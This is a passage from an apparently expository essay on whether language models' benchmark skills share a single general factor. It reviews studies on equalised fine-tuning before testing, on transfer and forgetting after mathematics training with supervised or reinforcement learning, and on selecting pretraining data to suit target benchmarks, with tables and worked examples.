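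The daily testing of 101 adults has no close counterpart in language models either. A finished model's parameters stay the same from day to day, and the model doesn't get tired or improve by taking a test unless someone trains it on the results. But models are much easier to experiment on, because researchers can keep a copy of the original and compare it with the trained version. Psychologists can't see how the same person would have turned out without the training, so they need large groups and random assignment.

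## What happens to the factor when every model gets the same training for the test?

One research group fine-tuned copies of dozens of language models and then recalculated the general factor. The work began with a complaint that some models have had more training for benchmarks than others.

### Unequal preparation

Some developers add example requests and answers to their pretraining data, or rewrite part of the data as questions and answers. Others choose the data mixture that gives the best scores on popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call all of this training on the test task. Unlike training on leaked test questions, it gives the model practice at the kind of problem rather than the actual items. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine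 learning benchmarks*, compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one hasn't.

To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

accuracy = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to mention such practices in their reports, and 0 for older ones. So θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

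The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the training, presumably because newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

As a check, the researchers created such a lead themselves by fine-tuning older models on the same material. The fine-tuned models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without this fine-tuning. The lead disappeared after both groups received further training.

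The newer models' advantage could be very narrow. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored that way, newer models were at most about 1 point ahead. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, the lead grew to 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. At equal compute, newer models had apparently become better at picking from a list with no noticeable gain in knowledge, although picking from a list is a very limited skill.

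Unequal preparation could make the general factor look larger or smaller. Preparing a model for every popular test raises all its scores together, which strengthens the correlations between tests, while preparing it only for mathematics weakens them.

### Fine-tuning 61 models for 24 tests

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same training for each test, using a much larger set of benchmarks. Their 61 models came from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi) and had up to about 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. Each had at least 1,000 training examples separate from its test questions.

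The researchers first tested every model as released. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples for five passes. They tried three learning rates, which set how large each adjustment is, and kept the version that did best on questions used for neither training nor the final test. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and they tested each one on the benchmark it had been trained for. They call this procedure train-before-test and say it measures a model's "potential", as opposed to its performance out of the box.

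To see how well two benchmarks agreed on the order of the models, they used Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of models and asks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If one test ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the rankings match on two of the three pairs and differ on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

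The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. Of the 1,830 possible pairs of the 61 models, two typical benchmarks ranked about 440 in opposite orders before fine-tuning and about 220 after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics tests had agreed only moderately before fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

The general factor grew too. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, while the second's fell from 13% to 7%. In an earlier version of the study, which used fixed training settings, the first component's share rose from 69% to 85%. The table shows the families with at least five models.

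| Models | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning | First component as released | First component after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.65 | 69% | 90% |
| Pythia | 0.25 | 0.88 | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% | 92% |
| Yi | 0.25 | 0.30 | 48% | 67% |
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 70% | 86% |

The choice of benchmarks probably strengthened the factor a little. The team dropped five because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve on them with fine-tuning, and another because its ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others. Most of the remaining tests are multiple-choice, and none involves writing software or working through a long task with tools.

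### Evidence for a deep factor

When every model gets the same training for the test, a single number per model is nearly enough to reproduce the whole table of scores. That number rises with pretraining compute, which fits the other evidence that scale accounts for much of the factor.

A test of plain text prediction supports the same conclusion. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts from 2025, which were too recent for any of the models to have trained on. Among base models, the resulting ranking agreed closely with the rankings on the 24 benchmarks after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. They left out the Gemma models, for which their software gave unreliable measurements. Differences that already existed between the base models therefore largely determined how well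 they did after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning did not create the common order.

It is less clear that the factor these benchmarks share is an ability separate from scale. Among models of similar size, agreement after fine-tuning was much lower. It was 0.28 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which means that two benchmarks put the same model ahead in only 64% of pairs. One dimension also describes the Yi family's scores poorly, even after fine-tuning, and that family's largest training run used less than twice the compute of its smallest. In the Pythia family, where compute varies about 170-fold, the benchmarks agree very well. These groups are small, and narrowing the range of models weakens any correlation, but the results suggest that the near-perfect single dimension depends on comparing models with very different amounts of training.

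### Evidence against inseparable skills

The same results count against the claim that skills can only rise together. In the factor model from earlier, z = λg + u, preparation for one test belongs in u. Fine-tuning every model on that test makes this part of u roughly equal for all of them, so it no longer affects how they compare, and g explains more of the remaining differences.

In this invented example, model A has more general ability, but model B's developer has already given it mathematics practice that raises its score by 15 points. Fine-tuning brings every model up to that level of practice on the test.

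| | Mathematics, as released | Reading, as released | Mathematics, after mathematics training | Reading, after reading training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Model B | 65 | 50 | 65 | 65 |

As released, each model leads on one of the two tests. After fine-tuning, A leads by 10 points on both, and one dimension describes all the scores. But B's developer did raise the model's mathematics score by 15 points relative to its reading score. The final columns don't show that gain because every other model has now had the same training.

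If all training worked only by raising g, extra practice in mathematics would have moved B up on both tests. The tests would have agreed from the start, apart from noise, and equal practice could not have made them agree better. In the first version of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) speculated that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark data correspond to how much each model trained on a given kind of task. If so, those components partly reflect developers training some skills more than others.

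The larger factor after fine-tuning therefore describes how models differ when nobody has specialised, and developers can still specialise.

Unequal preparation can't be the whole explanation, though. The Pythia models had almost identical preparation, since they all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. Yet their benchmarks agreed the least before fine-tuning (tied with Yi's) and the most after it. The low agreement before fine-tuning more likely arose because the models could barely do some of the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K until they were fine-tuned, so their earlier rankings on those tests meant little.

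Putting five solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model, also raised the average τ, from 0.52 to 0.61. That is more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from models' unfamiliarity with what a test required. That part of the disagreement is weak evidence about whether developers can build up one real skill ahead of another.

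### Skill, or familiarity with the test?

Fine-tuning on thousands of examples might teach a model new mathematics or only show it how to present what it can already do. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to narrow this down by using almost no training data. Their method has two stages of reinforcement learning:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
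2. The model answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times, and the algorithm rewards whichever answer is most common. No answer key is involved.

The rank correlation between models' scores on GSM8K and MathQA, the two mathematics tests that Zhang and colleagues used, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Rankings on a third test, a variant of GSM8K, already agreed with those on GSM8K and still did afterwards. Rewarding the majority answer could fit a model to those particular questions, so the researchers also trained several models on half of another benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. However, three mathematics tests cover a much narrower range of skills than 24 varied tests, and the method doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor sign that they are correct.

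Wang and Heckel also compared base models with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model went through the two stages, the lead almost disappeared. In a similar comparison on MATH500, a set of competition problems, a small Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

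If much of what developers had trained separately was test-taking, we could conclude less about separate skills from this evidence. But the two training stages are reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that some of the tuned versions had received, so the base models may have caught up partly by learning the same skill. The result is stronger evidence that the gain is easy to reproduce than that it was never a gain in mathematics.

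One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's output. It kept a consistent lead over the base models after all the models had the same training for the test. So some targeted training seems to add ability that a little practice can't supply.

Developers now use equal fine-tuning to judge much larger models. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, argues that a base model's scores are a poor guide to its rank after post-training, partly because a team can raise them early by mixing fine-tuning data into pretraining. The team therefore gave its model and three competitors identical fine-tuning before comparing them, and its model stayed in second place. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), however, reports that base models' scores on common knowledge tests correlated only weakly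 with their HealthBench results after instruction tuning. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with open-ended answers. Rankings that agree across mostly multiple-choice tests may not hold on tests with open-ended answers.

### The scores that are missing

Zhang and colleagues tested each fine-tuned copy only on the benchmark it had trained for. In the invented example, Model A's mathematics copy scored 75 in mathematics, but its reading score could have risen to 70, stayed at 60 or dropped to 50 without changing the table.

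The transfer matrix has 576 entries for each model, one for each pairing of 24 kinds of training with 24 tests. The experiment measures the 24 on the diagonal, where the training matches the test. It does not measure the other 552, which would show whether the skills can be trained separately. The case against premise 3 here is therefore indirect, because it relies on how unequal preparation seems to have affected the models before the experiment began.

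Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give some evidence about the missing entries. Training on their multiple-choice set for MMLU also closed the gap between older and newer models on the versions of ARC and HellaSwag with lettered answer choices, so practice in the format carried over across tests. Filling in the rest for the 61 models would only require running each of the 1,464 copies on the other 23 benchmarks, with no new training.

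## What does training a finished model on one skill do to its other skills?

Researchers have filled in some of those missing entries by training a copy of a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Most chose mathematics for the training, where a computer can check the answers. Mathematics training often improves other skills, sometimes by a lot. It also makes some skills worse, and which ones depends on the training method and the starting model.

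### Mathematics taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used two methods to train copies of one model on the same set of about 47,000 math problems. The model was Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model generated worked solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. One copy learned to reproduce long solutions, generated in the larger model's "thinking" mode, and another learned to reproduce short ones. For reinforcement learning, a third copy generated its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

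The team then tested every copy on twelve benchmarks, in three groups of four. The "other reasoning" group covers graduate-level science, programming, planning and healthcare exams. The "non-reasoning" group tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, follow instructions, spot made-up facts and use common sense about time. The table shows the average score in each group.

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
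|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(These averages come from the individual scores. Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

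All three copies improved at mathematics and, on average, at other reasoning. On the non-reasoning tests, reinforcement learning raised scores by about 8 points, while supervised fine-tuning on long solutions lowered them by about 25. The drop contradicts premise 3, because if training worked only by changing one underlying ability, any training that improved mathematics would also improve the non-reasoning skills.

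### How much of the gain is real?

To express transfer as one number, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. The relative gain on a benchmark is

(new score − old score) / old score

and the index for a group of benchmarks is

100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 0 means no transfer, 100 means the group improved as much in relative terms as mathematics did, and a negative index means the group got worse. After reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for non-reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning on long solutions, it was 68.6 and −41.2, respectively.

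Dividing by the old score gives very large weight to any test on which the original model did badly. On ACPBench, the planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 under reinforcement learning, a relative gain of 511%. The next largest relative gain in that group was 37%. The index calculated from the published scores is about 84 with ACPBench and about 15 without it. The non-reasoning index similarly depends on CoQA, the test of questions about a passage, and falls from 29 to about 5 without it. The index also becomes very large when mathematics barely improves. The copy that learned from short solutions gained least at mathematics but had the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5.

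The low starting score on ACPBench is also doubtful. A later study by another team scored the same base model at 54.3. Pretrained models often fail to answer in the form a test requires, so much of the apparent gain in planning may come from learning to use that form. On the other three reasoning tests, reinforcement learning added between 2.6 and 15.1 points, which is real and useful transfer but much less than the index suggests.

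Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for open models that other developers had trained for reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, every model trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3. The models trained with reinforcement learning had positive indexes, except DAPO-Qwen-32B at −6.8. These results agree with the controlled comparison but are weaker evidence, because the models differ in their data and starting points.

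### The same problems, different side effects

However, reinforcement learning does not always spare other skills. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's team. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base, and the other was a version of Gemma 3 12B that Google had already tuned to follow instructions. The table gives their scores on mathematics and on all 14 other tests, before and after training.

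| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 28.8 → 40.9 | 34.6 → 36.7 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Programming a simulation (DELTA) | 11.4 → 11.2 | 9.6 → 13.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
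| Scientific knowledge (Science) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
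| Safety (WildJailbreak) | 29.4 → 21.0 | 27.3 → 25.6 |
| Safety (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

The two models' scores changed in opposite directions on the first eight of the 14 non-mathematics tests. Some of those changes are tiny and may be noise, but on six of the eight tests both scores changed by at least 2 points. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma on four.

Gemma is less informative than Qwen because its mathematics score rose by only about 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen. Some of Qwen's gains also probably came from learning how to answer questions at all, which Gemma had already learned. Earlier tuning, rather than a difference between the two families, may therefore explain why some scores rose in one model and fell in the other. Either way, each model got better at mathematics and worse at several other skills, which is hard to explain if one ability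 controls them all.

Training the same model on nearly the same problems can have different side effects. In Huan's run, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score for following instructions by 0.8 points and its score for spotting made-up facts by 5.0. In Cheng's run, the same two scores fell by 6.6 and 6.7 points. Cheng's run was longer, at 200 steps instead of 140, and the two teams tested the models differently.

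In a second run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen on the mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. It scored 30.2 on programming contests, compared with 23.6 after training on mathematics alone. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition mathematics problems, it scored 46.2, compared with 33.1. Both runs had the same number of steps, so the second probably included slightly less mathematics. Its higher AIME score therefore suggests that the coding problems helped with mathematics too, although there was only one run of each kind.

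### How one lesson can both help and harm

Cheng's team explain the gains and the losses with the same mechanism. A pretrained model can already approach a problem in several ways, and training changes how often it uses each one.

To check this, they collected 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions before and after mathematics training, and used another language model to sort the responses by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one question, the model had to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. The original model used three approaches, and the trained model used one of them, based on binary search, all 16 times. About 13% of the trained model's responses used an approach absent from the original 16. Some of these approaches may be new, but 16 responses can easily miss an approach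 that the original model used rarely.

After training, Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt at the MATH500 competition problems rose from 73.0% to 87.1%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. The training had mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. But on BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, so the model either learned something new or began to use approaches that had been extremely rare.

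The mathematical version treats a response as two choices. Given a problem x, the model first picks a strategy z with probability π(z | x), and then uses that strategy to produce an answer. After training, the probability of using strategy z on a new problem x′ is

π_t(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [π_t(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the probability before training and π_t is the probability after t units of training. The fraction in brackets is the factor by which training has changed how often the model uses strategy z on training problem xᵢ. ∏ᵢ means that these fractions are multiplied over all the training problems, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that the probabilities of all the strategies add up to 1.

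The exponent c(x′, xᵢ) is the feature overlap between the new problem and the training problem:

c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′)·φ(xᵢ) / |φ(xᵢ)|²

where φ(x) is the list of numbers by which the model represents problem x. The overlap is 1 if the two representations are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It can also be negative.

Suppose a model has two strategies for one training problem. Strategy A works through a long derivation, and strategy B takes the answer straight from the text. The model initially uses each half the time. Only A gives the right answer, so training raises A's share to 90%. The fraction in brackets is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B.

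Now take two new problems that each have an overlap of 0.5 with the training problem. On both, the model used A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time before training. The formula gives

A: 0.4 × 1.8^0.5 = 0.537

B: 0.6 × 0.2^0.5 = 0.268

After rescaling, the model uses strategy A 67% of the time and strategy B 33%. If a new problem is a physics calculation that only A can solve, the success rate rises from 40% to 67%. If it asks for a date stated in a passage, and only B gets it right, the success rate falls from 60% to 33%. The training caused both changes, although the model can carry out each strategy as well as before.

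A different model might represent these problems so that the overlap is −0.5. The same change on the training problem would then lower A's share on the new problems from 40% to 18%, reversing the gain and the loss. This is one way Qwen and Gemma could respond differently to the same mathematics.

Two of Qwen's failures show different kinds of loss. One test item required a single call to a software tool for five facts about axolotls. The original model made the call correctly. The trained model made the same call, but then invented a continuation of the exchange and repeated the call, which made the response wrong. It could still use the tool but did not stop after the first call. The other item asked whether the magazine *First for Women* began before *Arthur's Magazine*, which dated from the 1840s according to the background text. The original model rejected this claim, but the trained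 model accepted it. This is an error of judgement, and it is less clear which strategy had become too common.

The formula assumes that the model's representations stay fixed during training, that the training problems don't overlap with one another, and that all problems draw on a shared list of strategies. These are strong assumptions, and real training does change the representations. The comparison with the measured scores is only qualitative, because the researchers did not estimate the overlaps and use them to predict each gain or loss. The theory shows that reweighting could produce this pattern, and the counts of approaches make that explanation plausible for Qwen.

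### What a model forgets

Supervised fine-tuning reduces a model's other skills more, and more often, than reinforcement learning does. Cheng's team also trained both models on 40,000 worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3 to 63.0, far more than under reinforcement learning, and its score on graduate-level science rose from 42.4 to 56.1. But Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 non-mathematics tests, and Gemma got worse on all 14.

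In their theory, reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, so the model still tends to use the same working strategies as before. Supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, so it changes a student model less if the student already tends to use strategies like the teacher's. This may be why Qwen, which is from the same family as the teacher, forgot less than Gemma.

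Some of this forgetting is probably a failure to give a usable answer rather than a loss of knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning, both models scored exactly 0.0 on spotting made-up facts. Each item needs only a "yes" or "no", so a model that was only guessing would be right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that the models had stopped answering in the required form. Both also scored 0.0 on scientific knowledge, where the researchers cut responses off at 4,096 tokens. A model that has learned to write very long solutions may not reach an answer within that limit.

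Huan and colleagues found direct signs of such a change in habit. They asked their models to write a resignation email and counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning and 158 for a copy trained with supervised learning. The 158 included "Wait" six times, along with "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical solutions but have no use in a resignation email.

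The learning rate may also explain part of the difference. It was 50 times as high in supervised fine-tuning, and larger adjustments could do more damage. But Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, examined Huan's models and found that the two methods had changed the parameters by almost the same total amount, so the direction of the changes seems to matter more than their size. A supervised run with a lower learning rate would test the effect of the learning rate more directly.

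It matters to a developer whether a model has lost knowledge or only changed a habit. If a skill disappears only because the model has started to ramble, a little practice in the right format may restore it, as it restored older models' scores in the fine-tuning experiments of the previous section. The developer could then keep the mathematics gain and recover the other skill with little extra training, which would make the skills easier to train apart.

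### Five parts of reasoning

Most benchmark problems require several skills at once, so a total score can hide a loss in one of them. Bai's team built a benchmark whose questions each target one of five behaviours: calculation, enumeration (listing every possible case), simulation (following a process step by step), fact retrieval and diagnosis (finding an error). The questions come from mathematics, science, coding and everyday tasks, with 50 to 200 questions for each pairing of behaviour and subject. The team tested Huan's 14-billion-parameter models and repeated the training on smaller Qwen models.

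The models trained with reinforcement learning had fairly even profiles. In the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, all five behaviours improved during training, quickly at first and then more slowly. Supervised fine-tuning gave uneven profiles. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the score for diagnosis in mathematics roughly tripled, while enumeration and simulation fell below their starting levels. At 14 billion parameters, calculation, simulation and fact retrieval in mathematics all fell below their starting levels.

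These results show that a model can improve at one part of mathematical reasoning and get worse at another, even when it is trained only on correct solutions to mathematics problems. However, part of the jump in diagnosis may be a change in style. A response counted as correct only if it also contained an explicit self-check, and supervised fine-tuning teaches models to write phrases like "let's recheck".

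A single ability would produce these even profiles, but they would also appear if each behaviour improved through its own practice, since ordinary mathematics problems exercise all five. The profiles also don't extend far beyond reasoning, as both kinds of mathematics training had weak effects on everyday tasks such as planning the structure of an article.

### Following seven tests through one run

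All of these experiments compare a model before and after training. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) instead followed single models through fine-tuning and checked whether their scores on different tests rose and fell together. This comes closest to measuring a correlation between skills within one model.

The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "a man is performing" follows from "a man is playing a guitar on stage", but "the stage is empty" does not. The researchers fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from one of two large datasets for this task, and at regular checkpoints they tested it on that dataset and seven others.

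A simple correlation between the test scores would mostly show that the model was getting better at the task. To remove this shared trend, Boglioni's team fitted a curve that predicts the score on each outside test from the score on the training dataset. The residual at checkpoint t is

e_t = s_t − f(r_t)

where s_t is the score on the outside test, r_t the score on the training dataset and f the fitted curve. They then correlated the residuals of every pair of outside tests.

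The researchers found strong positive correlations between the residuals for some pairs and negative ones for others. A pair that correlated positively in one model could correlate negatively in another, and the correlations did not become more consistent in larger models. These results match neither pattern expected if one ability determined all the scores. If the training dataset measured that ability perfectly, the residuals would be only noise and their correlations would be close to zero. If it measured the ability imperfectly, every residual would still contain a little of it, and all the pairs would tend to correlate positively.

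The final scores were uneven too. After fine-tuning, OPT 30B, a model from 2022, reached 86.0% on one outside test and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The outside tests include HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. A model that learns such a cue could gain on one test and lose on another, which would produce a negative correlation.

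This is weak evidence of real trade-offs, because large correlations can arise here by chance. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores, so two unrelated residuals can drift slowly and often appear to move together or in opposite directions. On tests where a model never does much better than guessing, the residuals are mostly noise. The experiment also covers only one type of task and two model families, OPT and OLMo 2, with up to 32 billion parameters. Still, all eight datasets test the same task, so a common ability should be easy to find. If scores on such similar tests don't have a stable relationship within a run, there is little reason to expect one between mathematics and tool use.

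### Broad transfer, uneven proportions

Several recent experiments found that training on one task improved performance on quite different ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scores the answers. It reports that the chat training improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as the mathematics training did. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to construct counterexamples to mathematical statements and improved on four standard mathematics benchmarks that were not part of its training. That improvement came during reinforcement learning, not during the imitation stage before it.

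*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for models trained on one of four domains and tested on another. The trained model did better than the original in nine of the twelve possible pairings. Training on mathematics improved all three other domains, most of all general reasoning, which gained 25.9 points. These figures are guaranteed minimums for accuracy, not measured scores, so they are better for comparing domains than for judging the exact size of the gains.

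Transfer this broad is some evidence for a common ability. But if a pretrained model already has many skills that it uses unreliably, almost any reinforcement learning might make it use all of them more reliably. The chat result fits that explanation well, since chatting teaches little mathematics. Such gains may shrink after thorough post-training, and Gemma's small improvement is consistent with that.

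Broad transfer is also compatible with separable skills. As the earlier worked example showed, a single ability requires the effects of different kinds of training to be proportional, so that the transfer matrix has rank one. Several results break that pattern:

- **Coding after mathematics training.** Both methods raised Qwen's mathematics scores. In Cheng's experiment, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.4 to 35.3 with reinforcement learning and fell to 18.8 with supervised fine-tuning. Huan's experiment had the same result, with a rise from 29.7 to 40.6 and a fall to 21.9.
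- **Chat and mathematics.** The two kinds of training had similar effects on mathematics and coding. But open-ended tasks improved more when the training used open-ended requests and a model to score them.
- **Database queries.** Training on these improved general reasoning and lowered the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics by 4 points. If one ability lay behind both, then mathematics training, which improved general reasoning, would have made mathematics worse.

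The first result is the most convincing because two teams found it in the same starting model and the differences are large. The third depends on a small drop in a bound.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, measured a transfer matrix for six domains by training small models on 1,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on questions about tables raised scores on simulation, which involves predicting what a program will do, by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. If the matrix had rank one, training on tables would have to raise scores about three times as much as training on mathematics for every skill, including mathematics itself.

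They also compared gradients, the directions in which training on each domain would adjust the parameters. To a first approximation, a small step of training on one domain helps another if their gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposite ones. The gradients for mathematics and coding were only weakly aligned with those for the other domains, and the alignment was often negative. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining had already included so much mathematics and code that further training mostly sharpened those skills.

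Mathematics was among the least useful domains to train on in one study and the most useful in another. The studies used different domains and training procedures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer can't look up how well training on mathematics transfers, and would have to measure it for the model being trained.

The largest test of rank is Jin and Ren's *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024). They fine-tuned the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models on each of 85 tasks. After each task, they measured how much the model had forgotten, meaning how much worse it had become at predicting about 140,000 documents of the kind it had seen in pretraining. If the table of these results, by task and document, had rank one, the model would always forget the same documents most, and the choice of task would affect only how much it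 forgot overall.

A rank-one table explained more than half of the variation, and a rank-three table more than 69%, so a large part of forgetting is the same whatever the model learns. Some of the rest is noise, but some follows recognisable patterns. For example, OLMo-7B forgot less about programming discussions when it learned to summarise and more when it learned certain kinds of paraphrasing. These results measure how well the model predicts documents, so they are only indirect evidence about skills such as mathematics or coding.

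They also tested whether a document's similarity to the new task predicts how much of it the model forgets. None of their four measures of similarity, including gradient alignment, had a correlation above 0.1 with forgetting. This is a reason for caution about Cheng's theory, in which overlap determines transfer, and about Yang's use of gradients, although both concern reinforcement learning.

The rank-one pattern was weaker in newer models. A rank-three table explained more than 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% for OLMo 2 on the same 19 tasks. Within a family, the rank required stayed the same or rose with model size. This suggests that what a more capable model forgets depends more on what it is learning, but the largest model in this comparison had 13 billion parameters, so extending the trend to today's leading models would be a guess.

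## Can the choice of pretraining data raise or hold down one skill?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already done most of its learning, but a developer can intervene earlier by choosing the pretraining data. To measure how much this choice matters, researchers train models from scratch with the same design and amount of compute, changing only the text. Some have used this method to raise a chosen skill, and others to keep a model from acquiring one.

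### Choosing documents to suit a test

Web crawls contain far more text than most developers want, so they filter it and keep what looks like good quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from a team at Apple, replaces the vague idea of quality with an explicit target. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, takes a set of benchmarks and looks for web documents that resemble their questions:

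1. A small language model converts the benchmark questions and about 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
2. For each question, the researchers rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it achieves for any question.
3. A fast classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of these documents and then scores the entire crawl, which is more than a thousand times larger than the sample.

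The team then trained models on the best-scoring 10% of the text and expressed the benefit as a compute multiplier, where 2 means that a model reaches the same score with half the compute. When they selected text for ten standard benchmarks, the multiplier on those benchmarks was 4.7 compared with unfiltered text and between 1.8 and 2.8 compared with the best existing filters. The estimates come from more than 500 models.

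Leaked test answers don't explain the gain. The researchers selected documents using only the benchmarks' practice questions, and using the real test questions instead barely raised the average score, from 62.3 to 62.4.

In the most useful experiment on whether skills can be trained separately, researchers selected training text for one benchmark at a time. Each row of the table shows a different 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens. MMLU consists of exam questions, and TriviaQA consists of trivia questions without answer options. In HellaSwag, the model has to continue a description of an everyday situation sensibly, and in LAMBADA, it has to supply the last word of a passage.

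| Text selected for | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 67.0 |
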